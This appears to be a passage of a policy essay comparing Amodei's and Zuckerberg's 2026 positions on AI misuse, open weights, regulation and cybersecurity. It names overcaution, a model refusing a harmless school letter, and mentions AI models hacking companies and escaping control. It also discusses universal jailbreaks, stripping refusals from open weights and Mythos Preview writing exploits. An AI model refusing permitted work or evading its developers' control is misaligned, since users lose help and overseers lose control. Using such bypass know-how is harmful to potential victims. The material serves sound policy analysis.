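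Imperfect safeguards can still reduce the risk a lot. In the bottom row of the table, a safeguard that stopped nine in ten of the attacks that would otherwise succeed would cut the chance of at least one successful attack from 95% to 26%. It would achieve much less if attackers could switch to an equally capable model without the safeguard.

### Defence in biology and in cybersecurity

Amodei wants better detection of outbreaks, cleaner indoor air, more protective equipment and faster vaccines, but he thinks expectations for defence "should be limited". A germ spreads by itself, while defenders have to notice it, develop a treatment and get it to huge numbers of people. In his Anthropic statement that July, he said this would take several years "in the best case", citing Operation Warp Speed, the US COVID vaccine programme. Future technology might reduce the attacker's advantage, but until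 then he wants to rely mainly on prevention.

Amodei rejects symmetric defence for biology because he expects attackers to gain more than defenders if everybody gets the same AI. In the January essay he also answers a claim close to LeCun's, that good AIs will take down bad ones. He says good AIs may fail to stop AIs that turn dangerous on their own if the dangerous ones use technologies that favour attack. That reasoning applies equally to an AI that follows a murderer's instructions.

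Cyberattacks worry Amodei less because they are much less likely to kill people, and because he sees "at least some hope" that defence could keep up if society invests in it. But in a footnote he warns that a country with the world's most powerful AI might be able to break into other countries' systems even if cybersecurity doesn't inherently favour attackers. So he thinks defences could protect people from attackers with similar AI, but might not protect them from one with a large lead.

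Amodei thinks the strongest actors are the most dangerous when the risk is a seizure of power, because they would have to overcome everyone else. But where destroying is much easier than protecting, he also fears small groups, since weak actors can do enormous damage and there are far more of them. Overall, he thinks people should probably worry more about governments and companies seizing power. He also warns that overreacting to bioterrorism could lead to a surveillance state, a real concern when one of the safeguards is monitoring what users ask.

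### Prohibitions, classifiers and their cost

Anthropic trains Claude on a constitution that mostly describes general values but includes a few absolute prohibitions, such as one against helping anyone make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. Because users can jailbreak any model, Anthropic added a classifier for biological weapons as a second safeguard in mid-2025, starting with Claude Opus 4.

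Amodei says an attacker would need advice on many obscure steps over a long period, so Anthropic looks for "universal" jailbreaks, which get a model to answer any question it would normally refuse. People sometimes claim to have beaten the classifier when they get Claude to reveal one fact, such as the genome of a virus, but he says it isn't meant to prevent that. He reports that the classifiers have generally held up well, even against sophisticated attempts.

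Mowshowitz thinks people can get around any classifier, and that classifiers work mostly by making misuse "sufficiently hard and annoying". If disturbed loners lack patience, as Amodei's best objection assumes, many of them should give up. Classifiers would do less to stop a determined group like Aum Shinrikyo.

For some models, the classifiers account for close to 5% of running costs. A company that spent $10 billion a year running such models could save about $500 million by removing the classifiers, while the rest of the world would bear nearly all the harm from any resulting pandemic. Amodei calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company gains by dropping its safeguards whatever its rivals do, though everyone is better off if they all keep them. He therefore doesn't trust voluntary action to last, including Anthropic's own.

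In January, Amodei wanted governments to start with transparency. Large developers would have to publish their safety procedures and test results, as SB 53 in California and the RAISE Act in New York require. Anthropic supported both laws. Binding rules would follow once the dangers were clearer. He worried that legislators who wrote detailed rules too soon would demand useless tests and provoke a backlash, though he thought the time for a law aimed at biological weapons "may be approaching soon".

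Mowshowitz finds these remedies too timid. He quotes Harlan Stewart, who accuses Amodei of reversing the burden of proof. In 2023, Anthropic said developers should allow for the worst case until they had good evidence against it, but Amodei now wants stronger evidence of imminent danger before governments take much stronger action. Waiting for that evidence is a serious problem with misuse, because the clearest evidence that a model can help cause a pandemic would come only after it had helped cause one. Tests can provide earlier evidence, but this helps only if legislators agree in advance to act on the results.

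### From transparency to mandatory testing

Amodei had changed his mind by June. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that the risks were "clearly here", pointing above all to the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. He now wanted governments to treat the most advanced models like aircraft, which must pass safety tests. Independent testers would examine whether each model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, whether people could lose control of it, and whether it could speed up AI research in ways that make the other dangers worse. The government could then block or reverse a release.

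The rules detailed in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) would cover developers whose models take more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train and who either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Independent evaluators would have access to each company's most capable models and unredacted risk reports, and would publish their own conclusions.

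To prevent arbitrary decisions, Anthropic also suggests limits on the government's power. For example, the responsible agency might be allowed to act only on a specific violation, not on its own assessment of a model's danger. A violation could be a missing evaluation, or a finding by the company or its evaluator that the model poses a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards. The agency might also have to ask a court to impose the penalty.

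The framework is weaker than the comparison with aircraft suggests. It requires evaluators to examine a developer regularly, but not necessarily before every release. The agency could fine a company, bar it from releasing more models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict access to models already in use. Restricting access would do very little about open weights that people had already downloaded.

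### What equal testing would mean for open weights

Amodei cites reports that in July some US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. More than 50 technology companies, including Andreessen's firm, backed the open letter against prohibiting open weights, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Denies Supporting Open-Weight AI Ban, Urges Safety Tests* (2026). Anthropic didn't sign, and some critics concluded that it wanted to suppress competition.

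Amodei replied in the Anthropic statement that such a ban would protect American AI companies from competition but do nothing about misuse, because terrorists are unlikely to run legitimate American businesses. He wanted mandatory safety testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. This goes further than the June framework, because testing before release can stop someone from publishing dangerous weights.

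Amodei also disputed the letter's claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite "at least as likely". He said rigorous testing before release should answer such questions, but it can answer only part of this one. Researchers can measure how much a model helps novices with a dangerous task, but the balance also depends on how fast hospitals, water companies and governments would put the same model to defensive use, which is hard to measure.

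The same tests could produce very different results for open and closed models. Suppose two companies train equally capable models, either of which could help a novice make a dangerous germ if it had no safeguards. One company hosts its model, adds classifiers and monitors users, and the evaluators judge the remaining risk acceptable. The other wants to publish its weights. Its evaluators, like Meta's testers, have to assume that attackers can train the safeguards away, so the model fails.

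In practice, equal testing would limit how dangerous an open model's underlying abilities could be, while a hosted model with the same abilities might still pass. Developers could publish weaker models freely, and they might also publish very capable ones if they could keep the dangerous knowledge out. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on "modular training strategies" as a promising way to do this. He is right that equal testing isn't a ban on all open-weight models, but it could stop the release of the most capable ones until such a method works well enough.

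Anthropic's framework also doesn't settle whether evaluators should judge a model's total risk or only its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of models already released. The choice matters a lot. Blocking a model that adds little risk stops few attackers. But if evaluators only check whether each model is much more dangerous than the last one released, a series of small increases could lead to a very dangerous open model that passed every test.

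Foreign developers are an even bigger gap. An American agency can't stop a company in China from publishing its models' weights, and someone Claude refuses to help can download them. Amodei admits that testing would have to be global to be effective, and that the Chinese government would have to agree. He thinks it might, because even dictatorships don't want bioterrorism. In the meantime, he hopes that restricting China's access to advanced chips will slow the development of models that US law can't reach. That could delay the problem, but American testing alone offers limited protection once the best open models come from other countries.

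### Self-interest and regulatory capture

The most common accusation against Amodei is regulatory capture, which here means using fear of AI to obtain rules that Anthropic can easily follow and its competitors can't. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, repeated it in August 2026 and argued that an agency for AI would leave models waiting in long queues for approval while China carried on without one. Fortune's Eye on AI newsletter covers the exchange in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei defends his approach to regulation* (2026). In an October column, *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, Doescher (2026) argued that Anthropic needs AI to remain an "effective oligopoly" unless its revenue keeps accelerating.

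Amodei replied to Sacks and other critics that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and give smaller ones an advantage. Many of the laws it supports exempt companies with low revenue or training costs, or apply only to the most advanced models. Fortune's columnist agreed with him and noted that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them.

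The exemptions address concerns about start-ups well, but concerns about open models less well. The developers most likely to undercut Anthropic are large ones that give away models nearly as good as Claude. They could exceed the framework's thresholds, and would find its tests harder to pass than a company that hosts its models would. Anthropic would profit from that, but it would also be the right result if published weights are more dangerous. Anthropic's interest is therefore a reason to want independent evaluators rather than to reject testing. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) similarly favours regulation but does not want to leave its design to Anthropic and OpenAI.

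Sacks also made an argument that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. He said that Amodei thinks advanced AI is too powerful to distribute, whereas Sacks and his allies think it is "too powerful to centralize". Amodei concedes that AI tends to concentrate economic power. He thinks open models solve only part of this problem, because training and running them still takes a lot of computing power. He says he wants rules that leave room for open models. His point about computing power is fair for the largest models, but it does little to reassure someone who fears that a few companies and a government will decide what everyone's AI may do.

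### Whether he is asking for enough

In January, Amodei had called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", and Mowshowitz made this one of his main complaints. By September, Amodei was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing the risks could keep up. A slower pace would help against misuse if governments used the time to prepare, for example by stockpiling protective equipment.

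Anthropic's lobbying didn't match this urgency. In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that the company had circulated in Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Developers could pay their own evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the results.

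Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that Anthropic's draft bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, another federal proposal, and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it already was. The word "imminent" is a particular problem for open weights, because a model that could guide someone through months of work might not pose an imminent risk on the day of its release, and nobody could withdraw it once it did.

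Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft translated the June framework into legislative language for a few congressional offices and left out some of what the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and objects that a company circulates a bill to show what it is asking for, so offering this one was still "a very bad sign". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company said it would revise the text.

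Amodei himself has continued to argue for stricter rules. In November, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether people can misuse an AI for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them. His proposed principles for legislation include testing, auditing, and evaluators who work inside AI companies with employee-like access (Mowshowitz, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026). In December, he said that he hadn't read the draft bill and that his team had gone beyond its task (EconoTimes, *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, 2026). That may explain the mismatch between the draft and his proposals, but Congress still has no text from Anthropic that would give the government power to block releases as broadly as Amodei proposed in June.

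## Meta's "The Future is for Everyone" (2026): balance of power as the answer to misuse

While Amodei was asking governments to test advanced models, Zuckerberg was arguing that wide access to them would itself keep people safe. He made the case briefly in *The AI Future Is for Everyone* (Zuckerberg, 2026), published in the Wall Street Journal on July 28. Thirteen days later he developed it in Meta's 6,500-word essay *The Future is for Everyone*. The essay is Meta's first full answer on malicious users, whom he had ignored in his 2025 letter. One section proposes policies against cyberattacks, bioterrorism and other misuse.

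Zuckerberg thinks people and institutions with competing interests keep one another in check, as the parts of a democratic government do. He thinks no single AI could be benevolent to everyone, because people want incompatible things, so he would rather have billions of AIs, each serving one owner, than one AI or a few experts deciding what is best. In an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg*, he told Mike Allen that centralization worried him more than any specific risk other people talk about.

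### The lawyer and the hacker

Zuckerberg argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when they were in the wrong. If everyone had one, he thinks justice would be fairer than it is now, when one side can often afford much better representation. He reasons the same way about hacking. One person with a cybersecurity superintelligence could break into almost any system, but if everyone had one, people would use it to make every system more secure than it is today.

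Some invented numbers show why the lawyer example is persuasive. Suppose each side's chance of winning equals its share of the legal skill in the courtroom. A tenant with 1 unit of skill faces a landlord with 9, so she wins 10% of the time. If each of them then gets an AI lawyer with 1,000 units of skill, the totals become 1,001 and 1,009, and her chance rises to almost 50%.

The same arithmetic is alarming when the weaker side is a thief. A thief with 1 unit of skill who attacks a bank with 99 succeeds 1% of the time. If both get the same AI, worth 1,000 units, he succeeds about 48% of the time. Equal AI makes unequal contests more even, which is welcome in court, but most people want banks to keep their large advantage over thieves.

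Zuckerberg would reply that the bank can use its AI to repair flaws before the thief arrives. That is a good reply for software, but it doesn't rely on the lawyer example, which depends on both sides being equally strong. Courts also protect defendants in ways that victims of hacking can't count on. A defendant knows about the case and has time to answer it, and a judge holds both sides to the same rules. Even if everyone has a lawyer, those lawyers must refuse some requests. They may not forge evidence or help a client plan a crime, and they can lose their licence if they do.

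Both examples compare a world in which one person has superintelligence with a world in which everybody does. Many of Zuckerberg's opponents instead want a hosted AI that everyone can use but that refuses some requests. Such an AI might repair a user's software but decline to break into a stranger's. These requests are hard to tell apart because both start with finding a flaw, but a world with this kind of AI is much closer to the one in which everybody has superintelligence than to the one in which a single person does.

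The examples also assume that people use the AI they have access to. Frazier (2026) largely welcomes Zuckerberg's vision in *Manifesto Destiny*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, but points out that fewer than 3% of American households pay for AI tools. Many more use free ones, but not for the long, complicated jobs that Zuckerberg has in mind. Austin (2026), in *When an AI Manifesto Runs Into Reality*, reports that 22% of Americans have no broadband at home and a third of the world's people have no internet access. Zuckerberg says wide access would secure the "long tail" of systems, the many small ones that no expert looks after. It could, but an attacker needs to find only one unchecked system, and the owners of these systems may be among the last to ask an AI for a security check.

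### Good guys with guns

In Open Forum's *Balance of terror*, David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute replied to the Wall Street Journal article. American gun advocates say that only a good guy with a gun can stop a bad guy with a gun. Wroe compares Zuckerberg's plan to giving very big guns to all 8.3 billion people and hoping the good guys outshoot the bad ones. He points out that strategists made careers of working out how two nuclear powers could avoid war, and that billions of players would be much harder to keep in balance.

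The gun comparison is a little unfair to AI in cybersecurity, because an AI that finds a flaw in a program can often write the repair as well. Wroe accepts that AI is more than a weapon, and his objection about timing is stronger. He warns that even if the good guys eventually come out ahead, there could first be a period of "cyber and other security carnage". Zuckerberg partly concedes this. He expects systems to become more secure "over time", and says this will be "definitively true" once superintelligence makes most of the world's code verifiably secure. For the near term, he asks for special help to protect critical systems.

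Wroe also noticed that the newspaper article treated biology differently. According to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026), Zuckerberg relied on broad access for cybersecurity, but for biological risks he wanted governments and other institutions to coordinate on deploying advanced models responsibly. Wroe concludes that a strategy that needs an exception for the most dangerous use can't be very reliable against cyberattacks either. That doesn't follow, because defence may be easier in one domain than in the other. The exception does show that balance of power isn't a general theory of safety, so someone has to work out whether equal access would help against each kind of attack.

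Wroe also objects to the choice Zuckerberg offers between wide access and control by a few. He says the real alternative to access with few or no safeguards is regulation by elected governments. Zuckerberg answers that restricting what individuals can do "leads us down the path of centralization", but a rule against helping people make nerve agents leaves users with nearly all of an AI's power.

In Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, Casey Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, compares superintelligence to the dragons in the television series *House of the Dragon*, in which a dynasty with a near-monopoly on dragons splits and both sides keep some. The comparison illustrates that two sides can fight even when their weapons are equally terrible.

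In *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, Chan and Ortutay (2026) report that Anthony Aguirre doubts anyone could control advanced AI at all. Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group that wants a pause in advanced AI development. Chan and Ortutay also mention that AI models, including one of Meta's, had recently hacked other companies at least three times. Aguirre is mostly worried about AI acting on its own, but his criticism also applies to the balance of power, which works only if the defenders' agents don't do damage themselves.

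### More power for the defenders

Zuckerberg relies on equality elsewhere, but his answer to misuse is to give defenders an advantage. He writes that free societies let people have tools that can do harm, but police and armies have more weapons and better intelligence. He wants the same for AI, where defenders "must always have a greater balance of power and resources". He says they will have more computing power, so they can get more intelligence out of the same models, and in some cases they will have more advanced models too.

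This is defender superiority, whereas the claim that everyone would be safer if everyone had a cybersecurity superintelligence is symmetric defence.

Both claims can be true if everyone has the same model and defenders run more copies of it. In the bank example, 99 copies against the thief's one would bring his chance of success back down to 1%. Zuckerberg made a similar argument about computing power in 2024. "The Future is for Everyone" adds that defenders may sometimes have better models as well. In those cases, access is no longer equal.

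The extra computing power may not go to the right people. Goodman (2026), in *Zuckerberg’s AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute*, notes that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle reportedly own more than 70% of the world's AI computing power, and that Meta is trying to catch up. She objects that these companies alone would decide how much people get. Hospitals and water companies would have to buy theirs, and Meta plans to sell extra computing power by auction. A gang that expects to extort $1 million from a small hospital could easily outbid the hospital.

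Goodman wants governments to require owners of computing power to serve customers without discrimination and disclose who gets it. She also suggests that companies building data centres reserve some capacity for charities, local governments and schools. She proposes this for the sake of democracy, but it would also give computing power to some of the defenders least able to pay for it.

Zuckerberg gives a reason not to rely on hardware alone. He says an AI that improves itself might get 100 times as much intelligence from each gigawatt of power. If it ran on 1% of the world's hardware, it would then have slightly more intelligence than everything running on the other 99%. He is worried about an AI escaping human control, but any attacker with software that much more efficient would have the same advantage. A criminal is unlikely to get such software first, but a hostile state might.

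### What he wants companies and governments to do

For cybersecurity, Zuckerberg wants the leading AI companies to lend engineers to the government to help protect critical infrastructure. He also wants them to share intermediate training checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved before training ends. Government staff could use the unfinished model to find flaws in a power grid, for example, and start repairing them before the public gets the finished one. Frazier considers this more flexible than letting the federal government screen models for up to a month.

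The proposal is sensible, and it gives defenders a head start without taking anything away from ordinary users. How much it helps depends on how long the repairs take and how many flaws the finished model can find that the unfinished one missed. Zuckerberg doesn't want releases to wait for the repairs, because he thinks slowing American releases by even a month could put the country's lead at risk. If the repairs take longer than the rest of the training, attackers will get the model before all the flaws are fixed.

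He makes an exception for when American companies are more than a few months ahead, in which case "taking more time to mitigate new risks may lead to safer solutions". So he accepts that a delay can make people safer, and objects to it mainly because of foreign competition. His position is closer to Amodei's than the tone of their essays suggests.

Zuckerberg also wants AI companies to help law enforcement identify people who try to misuse their systems. To guard against biological and chemical attacks, he wants companies to keep reducing the risks in their models and governments to limit the production and distribution of harmful materials. He expects physical materials to be easier to control than knowledge. Finally, he wants the Food and Drug Administration and other regulators to approve new treatments faster, so that people can get cures and vaccines for new threats.

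Most of these biological measures have little to do with the balance of power. A rule about who may buy a dangerous chemical works the same way whether one person has superintelligence or everybody does. Zuckerberg has added several older defences to his theory, which improves his policy but also suggests that he doesn't expect equal access to be enough.

### The limits he accepts

Zuckerberg asks for "additional humility" about biological and chemical risks because there are few precedents. Bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely caused serious trouble, perhaps because making them pays less than hacking. He says "we should adjust our strategy" if harmful examples begin to appear.

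He also accepts "important legal and safety boundaries" on what agents will do for their owners, though he clearly wants few of them. He complains that a rival's model refused to help with a letter to a school's prospective parents on the grounds that standardised testing is unethical. Meta uses "alignment" to mean that an agent shares its owner's goals and values instead of the company's.

Austin, who used to be Meta's vice president of civil rights, asks what happens if an agent's owner values bullying, or wants a strategy for oppressing a whole community. In the essay, only Zuckerberg's boundaries would stop the agent from helping, and he doesn't say what they are. A ban on illegal acts would cover fraud but not the many forms of cruelty that are legal. Austin also says Meta doesn't hold its open models even to the harassment and misinformation rules that still apply on its social networks.

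Zuckerberg argues that if billions of people use and scrutinise personal agents, Meta will have solved alignment with individuals' interests. At most, that would show that the agents serve their owners well, which is a problem when an owner wants to hurt somebody.

Zuckerberg's most concrete concession is a promise that Meta's independent board will approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each release meets them. He now says that it isn't in his, Meta's or the world's interest for him alone to decide how Meta deploys superintelligence. Under the safety framework that Meta published in April, the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk approves a model for release, and the board has only a general duty of oversight.

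This could be a real check, because the people who want to launch a product would no longer write the test it has to pass. But Zuckerberg doesn't say whether the review would come before the release, or whether the directors could stop a model that failed. He also acknowledges that Meta is founder-controlled, and directors who depend on his votes may hesitate to defy him. Frazier points to earlier promises of this kind. In 2009 Facebook began letting users vote on some of its policies, but it later dropped the scheme. Frazier thinks the Oversight Board, which Zuckerberg set up later to review content decisions, has largely fallen short of expectations.

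### Policing what the company can't see

Zuckerberg promises both to help the police find malicious users and to offer a fully private mode. These promises are hard to reconcile, because Meta couldn't see or report a plot discussed in that mode.

He compares the private mode to WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, which encrypts messages so that only the sender and the recipient can read them. But someone who receives a threat on WhatsApp can show it to the police, whereas if someone plans a poisoning with a private agent, there is no recipient who could report the plan.

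Zuckerberg's best available answer is that safeguards can work without revealing what they detect to anyone. Meta could run a classifier inside the same sealed system as the agent. The classifier would block dangerous answers, count the user's attempts and lock the account after too many, without anyone at Meta reading the conversation.

Suppose a jailbreak works on one attempt in 20 and each attempt is independent. A user who gets five attempts has about a 23% chance of getting a dangerous answer, while one who gets 50 has about a 92% chance. A private mode with refusals but no limit on attempts would therefore do little to stop a patient attacker.

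Even with a limit, the police would learn at most that the software had locked somebody's account. Meta's engineers would also find it harder to find and fix new jailbreaks. Meta could reduce the danger by keeping some abilities, such as advanced biology, out of private mode. Zuckerberg doesn't propose any of this in the essay, but he could do so without contradicting it. He would have to give up some of the privacy or some of the help to the police.

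The conflict was not yet urgent when Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, on September 8. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), each agent runs on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer, in Meta's cloud. Meta's rules barred staff from accessing users' data, but the company could still technically do so. Meta planned a later version in which only the user would hold the keys.

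### Models that people can download

A model on someone's own computer is more private than any mode Meta could offer, and Meta couldn't count the user's attempts or lock the account.

Zuckerberg supports open models because he thinks they prevent centralization and help people secure their systems. He mentions that Hugging Face had recently relied on open models to patch vulnerabilities during a security incident. Chan and Ortutay report that Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, who does not admire Zuckerberg, also thinks shared access to open-source AI is important for protecting voting and benefits systems from AI hackers. But Lane wants open AI to come from many sources, because he thinks only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's.

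Downloadable weights fit the argument for equal access, since no company can take them away from a defender. They fit defender superiority only if defenders have something better. Zuckerberg could reply that Meta will publish its weaker models and host its strongest ones, so that a criminal with a download is always behind the authorities. That policy would be coherent, but he also writes that the most dangerous scenario for keeping control of AI is leading companies training powerful models and "keeping them for themselves". He would therefore have to argue that a company isn't keeping a model for itself if billions of people can use it as a hosted product. That seems reasonable, and it means that superintelligence for everyone doesn't require open weights.

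### Whether individuals or the authorities should be stronger

Zuckerberg wants a balance of power that "favors individuals", and he also wants the police and the army to have more power than the people they police. He suggests that the government might for a time have an advantage in using advanced systems.

These aims are compatible if the government is stronger than any individual but weaker than the public acting together. Suppose a country's citizens run 100 million copies of a model, its police run 1 million, and a criminal gang runs ten. The police's copies outnumber the gang's by 100,000 to one, but the public's outnumber the police's by 100 to one. Democracies already work roughly this way. The police can arrest almost anyone, but they couldn't control a whole population that refused to obey.

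However, a government that wanted to silence its critics could go after them one at a time, with the same advantage over a journalist with ten copies as over the gang. Courts, elections and a free press protect the journalist by restraining the police. Zuckerberg values such institutions, and the private mode would also help the journalist. But knowing how much AI each party has doesn't tell us whether a police force protects people or oppresses them.

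### Waiting for harmful examples

The promise to adjust if harmful examples appear resembles Andreessen's plan to deal with problems as they emerge. This approach would be sensible for fraud, but it works badly where the first example could be a catastrophe.

Zuckerberg could answer that warnings usually come before disasters. A would-be poisoner might fail, or the police might catch a group halfway through its preparations. He could also count test results as harmful examples. Then a model that guided novices through dangerous laboratory work in a test would be enough to change the policy before anyone got hurt. Meta's framework already requires tests before a release, so the company's written rules are more cautious than its founder's essay. He could easily reconcile the two by naming the test results that would make Meta hold a model back, but he names none in the essay.

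### What Meta had done by December 2026

Meta released several models in the months after the essay, on very different terms.

| Date in 2026 | Release | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| August 10 | Muse Glimmer | Anyone can download the weights |
| September 8 | Muse, a personal agent | People in the United States, free or for $20 or $100 a month |
| October 12 | Muse Wonder | Developers through Meta's API, and users of Muse Code, its programming tool |
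| October 12 | Muse Wonder Full | Subscribers to Muse Code |
| October 15 | Muse Spark Open | Anyone can download the weights |

Muse Glimmer came out on the same day as the essay. *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (Chan, 2026) describes it as a lightweight model that can run on a personal computer and has a "permissive" licence. The download name in Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B* suggests that it has about 30 billion parameters.

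Axios reported that Meta had also promised to publish the weights of a version of the much larger Muse Spark 1.2 in the coming weeks. Meta released them about nine weeks later as Muse Spark Open. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says the model has 816 billion parameters and runs on two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers. A household probably wouldn't buy those for everyday tasks like meal planning, but a criminal group could afford them.

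The release of Muse Spark Open is the best test so far of how Meta treats misuse of open weights. Meta had rated earlier versions of Muse Spark high risk before safeguards, and in its April framework it tells testers to assume that attackers will retrain an open model. Meta says it gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training because the weights would be open, and that the model met the thresholds of the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. Meta refers readers to a model card for detailed results and promises a full evaluation report.

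On the same day, PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) announced tools for training the model further. These tools are as useful for removing the model's refusals as they are for adapting it to a company's work. That hardly matters if the model is safe to publish because it lacks dangerous skills. But if it is safe mainly because it was trained to refuse harmful requests, the protection may not last long once a determined user has the weights. The most informative test would therefore measure what the model can do after experts have tried to retrain it, and a high refusal rate at release would be much weaker evidence.

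Meta has not treated its newer models the same way. Constantin's *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that when Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 in September, it wouldn't say whether it would publish the weights. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduces the company's most capable models as hosted ones. Muse Wonder will reach users of the Muse agent later, starting with subscribers, and Meta says it will use Wonder to develop specialised models for everyone else.

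Meta has a safety reason to host Muse Wonder. Pogorelec (2026), in *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf*, reports that the company couldn't rule out high chemical and biological risk without safeguards, and rated the remaining risk moderate or lower with them. So the best models go first to people who pay, everyone else gets something less capable, and the weights Meta gives away come from an older model. The thought experiments, by contrast, assume that everyone has the same superintelligence. Paid access doesn't give defenders a clear lead either, because a ransomware gang can pay for a subscription as easily as a hospital can. For Meta's strongest models, protection against malicious users depends mostly on refusals and the company's ability to cut off access, much as it does at Anthropic.

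In its October announcement of Muse Spark Open, Meta wrote that the model had met the thresholds "our framework requires for release". The announcement didn't mention the board, so it doesn't show whether the directors had approved those thresholds or reviewed the decision to publish the weights, which Meta can't take back.

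## Cybersecurity: does giving everyone the same AI favour defenders?

Andreessen, LeCun and Zuckerberg all expect AI to make computer systems safer, and even Amodei sees some hope for defence in cybersecurity. Software suits symmetric defence well because attackers and defenders can use the same discovery. If an AI finds a flaw in a program, a criminal can use it to break in, and the program's developer can repair it. Once a computer's owner installs the repair, the criminal can no longer use that flaw to break into that computer.

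### How defences can improve while victims multiply

The outcome depends on whether owners install the fix before attackers exploit the flaw. Suppose a million systems run a program with a serious flaw. The developer releases a fix, and 98% of owners install it in time. The other 20,000 systems stay exposed.

Whether AI has made things better also depends on how many exposed systems attackers can reach. Suppose that before AI, owners repaired 90% of a million systems in time, leaving 100,000 exposed, but skilled attackers were scarce and broke into 1,000 of them. With AI, 20,000 systems are exposed, but automated attacks break into half of them, or 10,000. The number of victims has risen tenfold even though the number of exposed systems has fallen by four fifths. To get back to 1,000 victims, owners would have to repair 99.8% of systems in time, or something else would have to keep attackers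 out of 95% of the exposed ones.

The owners who are slowest to install updates often have the most to lose. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, points to medical devices and industrial control systems, which often have fixed maintenance windows or can't go offline for an update.

### Why more searching can help attackers first

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when attackers and defenders both put more effort into finding flaws. Suppose a program has *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them at random and the defender independently finds *D*. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed, and on average there are *A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N* of these. For a program with 100 flaws and equal effort on both sides, the formula gives these results:

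| Flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker knows |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 30 | 21 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 70 | 21 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

At first the two sides mostly find different flaws, so more searching gives the attacker more to use. Past the halfway point, the defender has found so many that fewer and fewer are known only to the attacker. If the defender always finds twice as many flaws as the attacker, the peak in flaws known only to the attacker falls from 25 to 12.5. A stronger defender therefore makes the bad period milder but doesn't remove it.

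Garfinkel and Dafoe list four conditions that together produce this pattern, in software or elsewhere. First, a defender who fully covers a weak point can stop attacks there. Second, with enough effort, the defender can cover every weak point. Third, if the defender puts in less effort than that, the attacker will probably find a weak point left open. Fourth, an attacker who gets through anywhere does real damage, but otherwise does almost none. Missile defence probably fails the second condition, because interceptors get in one another's way if a ship fires too many at once. More missiles on both sides would then help the attacker.

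Software may fail it too, because programmers keep adding code with new flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave this out of their basic model, but they think defenders would clearly win if they could find most flaws faster than programmers add them. They also show that defenders do better when both sides tend to find the same flaws. This is encouraging for symmetric defence, because two copies of one AI probably search in similar ways.

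But the formula also assumes that the defender repairs every flaw it finds. Suppose each side finds 90 of the 100 flaws, and the defender repairs only nine before the attacker strikes. The attacker then has about 82 usable flaws, instead of the nine it would have if the defender had repaired all 90. In 2026, finding flaws became much cheaper, but repairing them did not.

### What Mythos Preview found

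Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but did not release it to the public. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight, and by morning it had written a working exploit, a program that uses a flaw to break in.

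Anthropic hadn't trained Mythos Preview specifically to exploit software flaws. A month earlier, the company had written that its Opus 4.6 model was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. In one test on Firefox flaws, Opus 4.6 had produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the test with Mythos Preview, it produced 181. Anyone who had favoured releasing Opus 4.6 because it helped defenders more than attackers could not have used that argument for Mythos Preview.

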